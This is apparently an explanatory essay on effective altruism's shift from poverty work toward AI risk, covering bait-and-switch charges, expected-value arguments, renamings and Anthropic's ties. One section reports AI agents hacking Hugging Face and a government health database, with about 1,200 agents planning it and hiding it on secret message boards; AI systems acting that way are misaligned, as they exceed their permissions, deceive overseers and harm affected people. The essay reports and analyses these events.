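Weiss-Blatt uses a quotation about being "kind of quiet" in "public-facing spaces" as a headline. She introduces her evidence as coming from three community forums, but Gleiberman's references trace this remark to "Beware Systemic Change", a post on the blog Slate Star Codex published on 22 September 2015. Its author, the influential rationalist writer Scott Alexander, noted that several people wanted the movement to distance itself from AI risk to avoid putting off recruits. He conceded that even supporters of AI charities, including himself, agreed that they should be quiet about it in public.

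Alexander was stating a preference about messaging, and he stated it openly on his blog. The movement's interest in AI was also already public. That summer Dylan Matthews had reported in Vox how much of a movement conference was about AI. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan had noticed the interest too, and her essay on MacAskill and the movement appeared in the London Review of Books under the title *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*.

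Still, a preference about messaging can mislead people even if nobody intends to deceive them. In a 2013 LessWrong thread, *Bizarre Failures to Acquire Relevant Evidence*, a critic complained that many people around 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can behaved like dilettantes. MacAskill replied that the critic would not doubt their commitment if he knew them personally rather than through material written for newcomers. MacAskill was defending how seriously his colleagues took the work, not discussing which cause they favoured, but his reply fits Gleiberman's claim that newcomers and insiders met different versions of the movement.

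Philosophers call a moral view *esoteric* if, by its own standards, it would do better when most people do not openly accept it. Sebo (2024) tentatively concludes that effective altruism is partly esoteric, because doing the most good requires people to think indirectly, pursuing nearer aims chosen to serve the ultimate one. On that view, leading with malaria nets could be an ordinary use of this indirect approach. It becomes deceptive when the speaker thinks nets are unimportant and lets the listener believe the opposite. Yudkowsky comes close to admitting that attitude in his 2013 comment, but MacAskill does not in his 2012 comments.

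### Several groups arguing in public

The documents also fit a less sinister explanation, in which effective altruism formed out of groups that had different priorities from the start and argued about them in public, and poverty was the easiest cause to explain to strangers.

In a 2013 overview, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided the movement into four focus areas: poverty reduction, building the movement itself, the long-term future and animal suffering. As head of an AI safety organisation, he had good reason to present AI as the movement's real purpose, but he listed the long-term future as just one of the four. He also reported that people who accepted that nearly all value lies in the long-term future disagreed about how to secure it. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Paul Christiano, among others, had argued that reducing poverty might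 be a better way to do so than working directly on existential risk.

Karnofsky is a particular problem for the claim that AI was the plan "from day one", because he went on to run the movement's largest funder. When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, he published an essay called "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About". Gleiberman points instead to a GiveWell board meeting in January 2013, where Karnofsky said he had "really never believed" that evidence was the only way to do the most good. She sees this as rewriting history, because GiveWell had built its reputation on evidence. The remark does show that he regarded proven charities as a starting point. But he was talking about standards of proof, not AI, and GiveWell put the recording of the meeting on its own website.

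In April 2014, an editor wrote on the Wikipedia talk page for the movement's article (*Talk:Effective altruism/Archive 1*) that effective altruism seemed to be "only about charitable donations". A co-founder of CEA replied that they tried to define it far more widely. Someone who wanted the public to see the movement as only about donations would have had reason not to correct the comment.

Gleiberman can fairly reply that most donors and journalists did not read Felicifia or LessWrong, so openness there did little to inform someone who had heard MacAskill talk about malaria on television. Some people who joined in the middle of the decade later said they felt misled. Because she worked only from public material, nobody can rule out that founders wrote something more damaging in private emails.

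The early record does support the claim that poverty work lent credibility to work on AI, whether or not anyone planned it. In another early LessWrong thread, a defender of CEA explained that its staff had been meeting people in the British government together with the Future of Humanity Institute, and were preparing briefings on the risks of new technologies, including AI. Media attention to Giving What We Can had led to the meetings, and its supporters had no particular reason to expect that the discussions would be about AI.

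## The defence that concern about AI follows from its principles

Defenders of effective altruism answer the charges of drift and of bait and switch in much the same way. They say the movement promised to look for the best ways of helping others, not to work on poverty for ever, and that some of the people who looked concluded that making AI safer was one of those ways.

### A method without a fixed cause

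Chappell (2023) argues in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that the essence of effective altruism is a "cause agnostic commitment" to following the evidence about how to help others most. He treats the movement's present causes as best guesses that new evidence could easily change.

Two staff members at the Centre for Effective Altruism made a similar point in 2015, in the "big tent" reply to Matthews. They wrote that effective altruists look for the best way to solve a given problem but also ask which problems deserve the effort, and that this second question led some of them to AI. The two also said that the people who put AI first were a minority and that nobody could defend dismissing the suffering of the poor. They reported only that some effective altruists thought the number of people working on AI risk should be "quite a bit above zero". That modest claim is easy to accept, but it does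 not support the ranking that 80,000 Hours published a year later, which put AI more than a thousand times ahead of health in poor countries.

Chappell also answers the concern raised in Quillette about people who lose help when donors change cause. He responds to Mark Goldring, then chief executive of Oxfam GB, who said in 2016 that a charity should not give up on children in South Sudan just because schooling is cheaper in Bangladesh. Chappell imagines a budget that could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children without a school place. He argues that some people always go without when money is short, so donors should try to minimise that number. This argument is harder to apply to a choice between bed nets and AI safety, because nobody can count the people an AI safety grant saves the way Oxfam can count pupils in both countries.

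In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill told Mounk that the movement's fundamental ideas were uncontroversial and that the real disagreement was about what follows from them. To get from "do the most good" to "fund AI safety", a donor must believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and that extra money can make one less likely, and must be willing to act on estimates that nobody can check. Concern about AI therefore follows from the movement's principles only for people who also meet these conditions.

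The history is also more complicated than the defence suggests. Crary (2026) rejects the usual story that longtermism is a late form of effective altruism that grew out of work on poverty, and places its origin in Silicon Valley. She is at least right that the worry about AI is older than the movement. Some early members were already worried about AI when they joined, and the movement's method gave them a way to argue for that concern. Karnofsky's change of mind about AI at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supports the defence better.

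### Singer's column against the Trump administration

Singer defends the movement's work on AI, although AI has never been his own top priority. His October 2026 column for Project Syndicate responded to a US Department of War post that put the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of President Trump saluting. He traced the administration's attack to a Fox News interview on 15 September, in which Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Amodei's call for a slowdown came from a deeply rooted and "dystopian" ideology.

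Singer mostly replies that AI safety is only part of what the movement does. He points to the donations that GiveWell has directed and to The Life You Can Save, the organisation he founded, which has raised more than $140 million for charities working on health, education and poverty. He also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement. Of these, 61% would have put its resources into relieving the present suffering of people and animals, and 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. In the Associated Press' *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* (2026), he said the picture of a movement "all about AI safety" was "a complete mischaracterization".

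The survey is weaker support than it looks, because Singer himself says that opinion inside the movement has since shifted towards AI. Poverty work did continue, and Chappell notes that Open Philanthropy alone passed $350 million to GiveWell in 2022. This is a good answer to officials who think effective altruism is only about AI, but a weaker one to Matthews and other critics of the movement's drift towards AI, whose better evidence was about what leaders talked about and worked on.

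Singer writes that he has never been an AI doomer and has often objected to the attention some effective altruists give to extinction. He defends work on AI because he thinks the danger is no longer distant and need not involve extinction. He mentions Bill Gates's recent remark that AI could cause a billion deaths.

### A billion dollars for nets or for AI safety

In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a hostile account of the movement, DataRepublican objects to reasoning such as the short calculation that favours spending a billion dollars on preventing a future AI catastrophe over spending it on malaria in children.

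Chappell puts the cost of saving a child's life through GiveWell's top charities at about $5,000. At that price $1 billion saves 200,000 lives, assuming the charities could spend so much without the price rising. About 8 billion people are alive today, and human extinction would kill all of them. Suppose the same $1 billion, spent on AI safety, lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025 percentage points. Then:

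8,000,000,000 × 1/40,000 = 200,000 lives

The two gifts have the same expected value, even without counting future people, but they are very different. The nets save roughly 200,000 people whatever happens with AI, while the AI grant has a 1 in 40,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference.

The required reduction in risk is the number of lives the nets would save divided by the number of people at risk. If AI threatened a billion people instead of everyone, the grant would have to cut the risk by 1 in 5,000.

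Whether a reduction of 1 in 40,000 is a lot to ask depends on how big the danger is to start with:

| Chance of extinction from AI without the grant | Share of that risk the $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 400 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 40 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 4 |

To justify the spending, someone who puts the danger at 10% needs to believe only that a billion dollars would remove one four-thousandth of it, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.01% needs to believe that the same money would remove a quarter. Much of the disagreement between the movement and its critics is about how likely the danger is.

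The figures for nets are uncertain too. Singer's column says that donors have directed more than $2.6 billion through GiveWell's recommendations and that this will save over 340,000 lives. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), published the same month, gives the same number of lives but a total of $1.4 billion, probably because the two totals count different things. The cost per life is therefore roughly $7,600 or $4,100, which puts the break-even point between 1 in 61,000 and 1 in 33,000. Counting years of life instead of lives would help the nets a little, because they mostly save young children. None of these adjustments changes the answer by more than about a factor of two, whereas sensible people can disagree about the effect of an AI grant by a factor of thousands.

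### Margins of error

No forecaster or trial could distinguish a 10% chance of extinction from a 9.9975% chance, a difference of 1 in 40,000. The comparison therefore depends on a number far smaller than the error in any estimate of it.

The expected number of lives saved could also be negative. The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times suggests that the movement may have sped up AI. If a grant did that and so raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000, it would cause 200,000 deaths in expectation.

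Loose estimates also tend to overstate the value of whichever cause ranks first. If a donor compares twenty causes, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the top-ranked cause is probably a good one, but it probably also ranked first partly because its estimate was too high. GiveWell's checks leave less room for this kind of error.

Chappell replies that uncertainty is no reason to stop estimating, and that donors who acted only on randomised trials could justify doing very little. He adds that favouring whatever is easy to measure is a mistake that anyone trying to do the most good ought to correct. He says many effective altruists think that almost any reasonable set of values makes work on existential risk worthwhile.

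Defenders can support this small number by deriving it from larger ones. Suppose that $10 billion of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, with each billion contributing equally. One billion then buys a reduction of 1 in 1,000, which is forty times the break-even point, so the donor could overestimate the reduction fortyfold and still do as much good as by buying nets. But this result depends entirely on the supposed reduction. If the $10 billion would cut the risk only from 10% to 9.99%, each billion buys a reduction of 1 in 100,000, and buying nets does more good. Nobody has observed $10 billion of safety research lower a risk of this kind, so both suppositions remain open.

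In a footnote about anti-capitalist revolution, Chappell calls it indefensible to pass up saving a life for a gamble that one doesn't even think has clearly positive expected value. By the same rule, a donor with no idea whether an AI grant helps or harms should buy bed nets instead. The defence therefore works for donors who have some reason, however rough, to think a particular project helps, but not for those moved only by the size of the stakes.

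Some academics have less patience with the whole approach. The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written several papers against the movement's arguments, reports that journals most often reject them because referees or editors think the positions he criticises are too poor to deserve comment. One editor found "silly napkin-math" in the arguments discussed in Thorstad's paper on whether AI systems would seek power. These are the opinions of a few referees, and that editor was not judging the comparison with malaria nets, but they suggest that reasoning people in the movement consider careful can look amateurish to outsiders.

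### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A different objection accepts the numbers but concerns where the calculation leads as they grow. DataRepublican mentions an effective altruist who argued that each year's delay in securing humanity's future forfeits 100 trillion (10¹⁴) potential lives. Replacing 8 billion with that figure in the calculation lowers the break-even probability to 1 in 500 million. As the figure grows, the probability keeps falling, until any project with a story about saving the future outranks saving any number of children from malaria, however unlikely the story is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and the wizard who wants $10 is an example of it.

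Chappell, in *All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, is inclined to treat an astronomical promise as a sign that its probability is correspondingly negligible. A wizard who raises his offer from a billion lives to a trillion gains nothing, because he becomes a thousand times less believable. Vasco Grilo, the forum member he was talking to, reached a similar result from statistics: if the average outcome is finite, then beyond some point larger and larger outcomes must add less and less to it. They still disagreed about AI. Chappell finds the enormous stakes of human extinction much more credible than the wizard's, and accepted that Grilo might not. Their rule gives a reason to dismiss the wizard's offer, but whether it also gives a reason to dismiss concern about AI depends on how believable one already finds the danger.

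Other defenders deny that the chances are tiny. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who once argued that fighting poverty might be the better way to secure the long-term future, gave three public lectures on the danger in 2026. According to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for better, but thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

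If he is anywhere near right, a warning about AI is nothing like a wizard's offer. But even if the chance of disaster is 50%, one donor's chance of preventing it is still tiny. Defenders can say this is true of most collective efforts. A single vote almost never decides an election, yet people do not usually think voters are being tricked. The comparison with voting seems fair for a field whose combined work plausibly matters, but much less fair for a project whose only attraction is the number of lives it says are at stake.

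### Leaving future people out

Many defenders now argue for AI safety based on the interests of the present generation. Chappell cites an argument by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that reducing the risk of global catastrophes is probably worth the money for the sake of people alive today alone. This appeals to defenders because it limits the stakes to about 8 billion lives, which mostly avoids Pascal's mugging, the problem of a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweighing everything else.

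It also spares them an argument about whether creating happy people is good in itself. Some philosophers think it is neutral, so extinction would be bad for the people it kills, but the absence of future generations would be no further loss. Chappell thinks this view is absurd because it implies that a good enough party for everyone now alive could more than make up for the end of humanity. He prefers a middle position that gives extra weight to people who already exist and some weight to those who might. But a politician or a voter can want AI companies to take more care without settling any of this.

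Future people also add less to the argument than they first appear to. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% a century, humanity could expect to last only about nine more centuries after surviving this one, not millions of years. Enormous estimates of the future population depend on the risk falling sharply after the present "time of perils". Thorstad calls the arguments for such a fall inconclusive, and says he chose that mild wording to let readers decide how badly the arguments fare.

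Longtermism has also become a public embarrassment. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published during the alarm of September 2026, called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. It called it troubling that so many people who warn about AI belong to those circles, but said the absurdity of the ideas does not mean AI is fine. An argument about people alive today gives readers who share this view less to object to.

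If only people alive today count, the break-even point rises from 1 in 500 million back to 1 in 40,000, so defenders need better evidence that a project works. The benefits of AI also matter more. Around 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. To be worth it, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1,300. This counts against a slowdown that adds little safety, but not against research that makes AI safer without delaying it.

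### Whether events have proved the movement right

In his English article, Singer writes that the movement "has been right for some time about AI". He says that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do as we wish, and that people have now seen this happen repeatedly. His examples include OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database, and similar hacks by Anthropic's agents.

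The most striking case is the Hugging Face hack, which some 1,200 agents planned and tried to cover up on secret message boards they had built, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated it, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would, but says it lacked two main things, agents that saw humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely.

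This vindicates some of the movement's claims more than others. The movement was right that AI would improve quickly, and its sceptics did worst on this point. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker of having thought it implausible, at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models from about GPT-2 in 2019, that AI would get any more intelligent. The hacks are good evidence that capable systems may act against their makers' wishes. The claim that such systems could kill everyone is still a forecast, though a less fanciful one than it seemed in 2015. Whether the movement's grants have helped is a separate question.

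Events have moved many people up the table in the worked example, towards the rows where a grant has to achieve less. They have also made AI a much less neglected cause. According to Singer's column, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who all lead AI companies, broadly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. An extra dollar probably does less now than it did when hardly anyone worked on the problem.

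In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. Someone could accept everything Singer says about the early warnings and still agree with Williams, because people who are right about a danger can be the wrong people to deal with it.

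### Being right and being candid

Whether AI is dangerous and whether effective altruism misled its recruits are separate questions. A charity that collects money for earthquake victims and quietly spends some of it on flood defences has misled its donors, even if there is a flood the next year and the defences turn out to have been a good idea. Similarly, the hacks of 2026 are not evidence of what a student heard on joining a local effective altruism group in 2014, or of whether the person running the group thought malaria nets mattered. If the danger from AI turned out to be small, that would not show that anyone had lied either.

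A real danger from AI would not answer the complaints about recruitment, because it would not excuse organisers if they hid what they thought most important. The Harvard Salient's *Investigation*, a hostile article in a partisan student magazine, quotes a Centre for Effective Altruism advertisement for campus organisers with a feel for which ways of presenting effective altruism, longtermism or animal welfare "might draw the most people". This is thin evidence of deception, since every recruiter thinks about presentation and the magazine quotes only fragments.

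Cause neutrality is a good defence against complaints about the focus on AI from people who knew when they joined that the search for the best cause might lead anywhere. It is a weaker defence against complaints from early members of Giving What We Can, whose pledge covered only poverty in developing countries.

Chappell argues for "a strong default presumption in favour of truth and transparency" and doubts that noble lies about morality are often justified. He is answering critics who want to discourage effective altruism because of its political effects, but his standard applies equally to an organiser who talked about bed nets while thinking them trivial. He does not investigate whether such organisers existed. He says he is defending the idea, and that how the movement behaves is a sociological matter "of limited philosophical interest".

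## Whether to lead with AI, keep many causes or use separate names

Effective altruists disagree about how prominently to present their work on AI. Some would put it first, some would describe it as one cause among several, and some would make it a separate movement with its own name. The choice affects how candid the movement is with newcomers, whom it attracts, and how far a scandal in one part damages the rest.

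### Putting AI first

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill described two attitudes he had met within the movement. Some people who worked on AI safety thought effective altruism could now fade away because AI safety had become a field with its own institutions. On university campuses, AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups. Others wanted to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill rejected both views. He wanted the movement to make helping society through the arrival of AGI a major focus, "but far from the only focus".

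MacAskill's proposal goes well beyond AI safety as effective altruists have usually understood it. He wants more people to work on what character AI systems should have, whether they could have welfare or rights, how they might manipulate people, and how a small group could use them to seize power. These subjects have almost no training programmes, while a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year, including equity. MacAskill suggested that at least 30% of the movement's teaching material should cover causes outside its usual ones, and that perhaps half of its online debate should be about the transition to AGI. He thought only about 15% of people should work mainly on the new subjects at first. But he counted AI safety among the usual causes, so these figures do not limit the total share of people working on AI.

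Toby Ord supported the wider agenda with a calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over, and a 90% chance that people squander most of the future's value even if it doesn't. The chance of avoiding both is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Eliminating either danger raises that chance to 10%, but halving both raises it to 55% × 55%, or about 30%. Ord thought halving both would probably also be easier than eliminating one. The result depends on the second danger being very large, so someone who expects people to manage well once AI is under control has much less reason to divide their effort.

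MacAskill thinks the core of the effective altruism movement adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed, asking what would help the brand instead of which ideas were true and important. He thinks the main effect was that online discussion withered, and he had the impression that communications staff wanted to play down the interest in AI. The movement had already drawn hostility from the left over its billionaires, from the right over a Californian AI safety bill, and from the technology industry over the firing of Sam Altman. He concluded that further controversy would do little harm, so effective altruists might as well say what they think.

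Leading with AI would be more candid than the introduction some newcomers got in the past, since a student who hears about AI in the first week can't later complain that organisers hid it. The claim that it would do little further harm to the movement's reputation is more doubtful, because a movement that already has critics can still gain more powerful ones, as effective altruism did in Washington a year later.

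Another reader, David Moss, thought a dislike of PR can make people confuse suppressing an idea with checking how others understand it. He considered suppression corrosive, but thought such checks were useful and too rare. For example, some people might take "extinction from AI" to mean the extinction of jobs. MacAskill agreed.

Other readers questioned the priority itself. Nick Laing answered that a movement can do a lot of good without new ideas, and pointed out that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill replied that movements often get stuck on old priorities, as environmentalists did when they opposed nuclear power. Another reader, zdgroff, agreed with much of the essay but worried that people would find it harder to see that the same principles can lead to different causes if more than 50–60% of the discussion were about AI. MacAskill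 had suggested half, which is close to that limit.

Wei Dai, who once worked in cryptography research, worried that some of the problems on MacAskill's list might take decades to solve. People whose careers and status depended on having solutions could become overconfident in them, which would make it harder to build support for pausing AI development. Another reader, cb, suspected motivated reasoning, because one of MacAskill's reasons was that the movement had become "intellectually adrift" and that the new subjects could revive it. The need to revive effective altruism is not evidence that people can do the most good by working on AI. But this objection does not address MacAskill's main reason, which was that the new subjects are important and neglected.

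A sceptic called Yarrow put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, and warned that a crash in AI investment could damage effective altruism's reputation more than FTX had. AI's progress since then counts against the forecast. The warning about reputation is harder to dismiss, because AI shares can crash even if the technology works.

### 80,000 Hours' bet on AGI

80,000 Hours had already committed to AI by the time MacAskill wrote. It gave three main reasons in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were in place, and staff lacked the capacity to cover AI safety well alongside everything else.

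80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI, and less to build the wider effective altruism community. Its job board would still list other roles but set a higher bar for them. Staff would choose topics for new material by how much the work helped AI go better rather than how closely it related to AI, so an article on biosecurity could still qualify. The organisation admitted that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It referred people interested in those causes to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

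80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed. Many of its staff already thought AI was the most important problem, so the change brought its public work closer to what they believed. Binksmith, a staff member, told readers that an explicit focus would help make the site clearer about what the organisation considered most pressing. This is more candid, and it weakens Gleiberman's charge that there are two versions of the movement, at least as it applies to 80,000 Hours.

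Some people still felt that 80,000 Hours had not been open enough about the decision. A young newcomer, in *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, accepted that the focus might be justified but objected that the community had too little say in it. Another critic thought 80,000 Hours was in effect saying that the comparison of causes was finished. Koehler, also of 80,000 Hours, replied that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

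On the forum, untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours promise in advance to return to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation's own statement said only that it planned to work out which signs would show that the strategy was going wrong. In January 2026 it replaced "AGI by 2030" in the statement with AGI within the next decade, because staff think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than earlier, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance. The strategy stayed the same, and without a promise like the one untanglerfish suggested, people who work on other causes cannot tell how far the forecast would have to move before the strategy changed.

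### Many causes under shared principles

CEA presents the movement more broadly. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. He saw the scrutiny since the summer as a chance to open up, because people had become curious about ideas "just strange enough" to misinterpret.

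People in the movement call this approach "principles-first". MacAskill strongly agrees with it, but worries that it can become an excuse for promoting the same causes as before. He compares effective altruism to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will back companies in any industry. He says about 90% of the companies it had recently backed worked on AI, although the only source he could find said over 50%. An organisation can therefore be neutral in principle and still put most of its effort into one field. He and Robinson disagree less about principles than about how prominent AI should be in the movement's public image.

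Keeping many causes may help to recruit people who would otherwise leave at the first mention of AI. At the movement's New York conference in October 2026, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes told AFP that the focus on AI had at first been "a little bit off-putting" and that he had been "totally wrong about it". He may have stayed long enough to change his mind because effective altruism also covered other causes. But his story cannot show how many people AI has put off for good, because those people do not attend the conference.

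The movement has kept growing under the shared name. Wiblin reported in his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with MacAskill that effective giving had grown by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion, and that the community was growing by about 20% a year. These figures are evidence against the view that FTX ruined the name, but they don't show whether people joined because of AI or in spite of it, or whether the movement would have grown faster under another name.

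A broad description of effective altruism is candid only if it includes the emphasis on AI, as Robinson's did. CEA cannot make everyone follow his example, because the movement has no leader or official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks this lack of central leadership is good even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". It also means that what a newcomer hears about AI depends largely on who runs the local group.

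### Separate names for separate work

In 2022 a co-founder of the effective altruism group at Microsoft argued on the movement's forum that buying bed nets and preventing extinction should no longer share a name. According to *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*, buying bed nets matches what most people mean by altruism, but preventing extinction doesn't, because even a completely selfish person has reason to want to prevent a catastrophe that could come in their own lifetime.

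The organiser thought the joint name drove away two groups of people. People who fear for their own families hear that they must first learn to care about people in the distant future. People who want to help the poor look up effective altruism, find that it is concerned with AI, and do not recognise it as charity.

The organiser had seen the second problem in the group's talks at Microsoft, which introduced Singer's drowning child and GiveWell's evidence and usually ended there because they had only an hour. The organiser sometimes feared that people who liked the talk would look up the movement, conclude that it was mainly about existential risk, and "feel duped", as though it had been a bait and switch. The organiser had no wish to mislead anyone, and the talk was accurate about GiveWell's charities, but it could still give a false impression of effective altruism.

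The post suggested two remedies. The first was to give the whole movement a new name and keep "effective altruism" for the charitable part, much as Google became one company under a new parent, Alphabet. The second was to start a separate movement to prevent extinction, open to people with no interest in moral philosophy. That movement could also pay high salaries without people worrying that this was unaltruistic.

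A commenter replied that self-interest is a poor reason to make a career of it. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, the whole field of AI safety could reduce that risk by a tenth, and one person does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That person lowers the risk by:

10% × 10% × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Lowering everyone's chance of dying by one in a million would save an expected 7,000 lives among some 7 billion people. The person doing the work gets only the same one-in-a-million reduction, and the commenter thought 20 minutes of exercise did more. The work therefore makes much more sense as altruism than as self-protection. The organiser agreed that this was true of career choices but pointed out that movements also need support from voters and governments. People who would never change jobs over a one-in-a-million difference may well back a law that protects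 them along with everyone else.

Others had raised doubts about the name itself. *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"*, another forum post, suggested that the label might put off skilled students and professionals and so limit the movement's growth, and recommended at least doing some market research. *General support for “General EA”* took the opposite view. Its author had spent years writing a book meant to start a similar movement, but decided to join effective altruism instead, partly because the name described the goal and attracted the right people. Surveys are a better guide than one person's experience to what the public thinks of the name.

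Splitting the movement would make it easier for each part to be candid, because nobody would need to explain why a talk about malaria led to AI. It would also make recruiting for AI work harder, since some people came to AI only after joining to work on other problems. A split would not change the past, and if the same people ran both movements, critics could call it another disguise.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

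Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, never had "effective altruism" in its name, and it did not mention effective altruism among its reasons for becoming Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explained that outsiders still thought of Open Philanthropy as the staff of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, although it now worked with many donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and "open" had become less accurate. In its early years the funder published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote about the possible drawbacks of people it hired, but it found this hard to keep up as it grew.

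The change mattered in practice because the funder's programmes became funds that other donors could join. A donor can now support work on lead poisoning without giving anything to AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), donors other than Good Ventures contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that so far in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the outside money had gone to global health. Letting donors choose among causes within one organisation may help the funder attract people who like one cause and distrust another.

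Critics might suspect that the funder also wanted distance from effective altruism after FTX. Its stated reasons don't rule that out, but they fit what it did, since it had started recruiting other donors before it chose the new name. The renaming makes its history slightly harder to follow, because grants and articles from before November 2025 refer to Open Philanthropy.

### Anthropic's leaders and the label

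Anthropic's leaders have gone further and distanced themselves from the movement. In a 2025 interview with Wired, its president, Daniela Amodei, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and that it struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". An early employee, Amanda Askell, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025) called such answers evasive and listed the company's ties to the movement. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge and had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, historically three of the movement's largest funders, were early investors. Robinson of CEA was then a member of the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control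 over Anthropic. Laing added that Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky had written on their 2017 wedding page that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Other forum members thought it unfair to use a wedding page against her.

More evidence of these ties appeared in 2026, when Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report, reported that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, investors and executives had signed the 10% pledge. They include the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Someone can give away a tenth of their income and still dislike the movement that promoted the idea, but so many signatures make it hard to believe that effective altruism had little to do with the company.

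An Anthropic employee on the forum, who identifies as an effective altruist, partly defended the company. They pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from within the movement, and that a journalist can make almost anyone look hypocritical by choosing the right quotation. But they also found the Wired quotations misleading on their own and wanted Anthropic to be less evasive. burner2 suggested saying instead that many people at Anthropic are motivated by effective altruist principles. The Amodeis could have said this without calling themselves members.

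Denying the connection also harms the movement. Ben West, another forum member, argued that if organisations draw staff and money from a shared community and never acknowledge it, people will have less reason to keep supporting that community. Marcus Abramovitch thought such caution had damaged the movement's reputation by hiding the people others would be glad to be associated with.

Distancing himself from effective altruism hasn't protected Dario Amodei much either. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that in September 2026 Trump's allies were targeting him as the face of AI "doomerism". His earlier ties to the movement were easy to find, and denying them gave his opponents something else to attack.

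A change of name also wouldn't remove financial conflicts of interest. One forum member estimated in 2025 that supporters of effective altruism might hold Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another, Jason, argued that people who hope these shares will fund their causes might go easier on Anthropic than on its rivals, or hesitate to propose rules that would hurt it. He thought outsiders would be right to discount some of the movement's advice on AI for that reason, whatever the people giving it called themselves. He suggested separating donors who hold Anthropic shares from the staff who choose grants.

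## The charge that its money manufactured fear of AI

Critics on the left and right say that effective altruist donors paid for much of the alarm about AI, but disagree about who gains from it. On the left, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by distracting from the harm AI already does. On the right, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, argues that the same talk is propaganda meant to hold the companies back.

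### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

In 2023 Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas that overlap in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, a former longtermist, explained the term at an event with Gebru, and Truthdig published the transcript as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* According to Torres, most people who hold these ideas want a future in which humans become digital, settle space and perhaps live forever, and they differ mainly over whether AGI is likely to kill everyone first, as "doomers" believe, or unlikely to, as "accelerationists" do.

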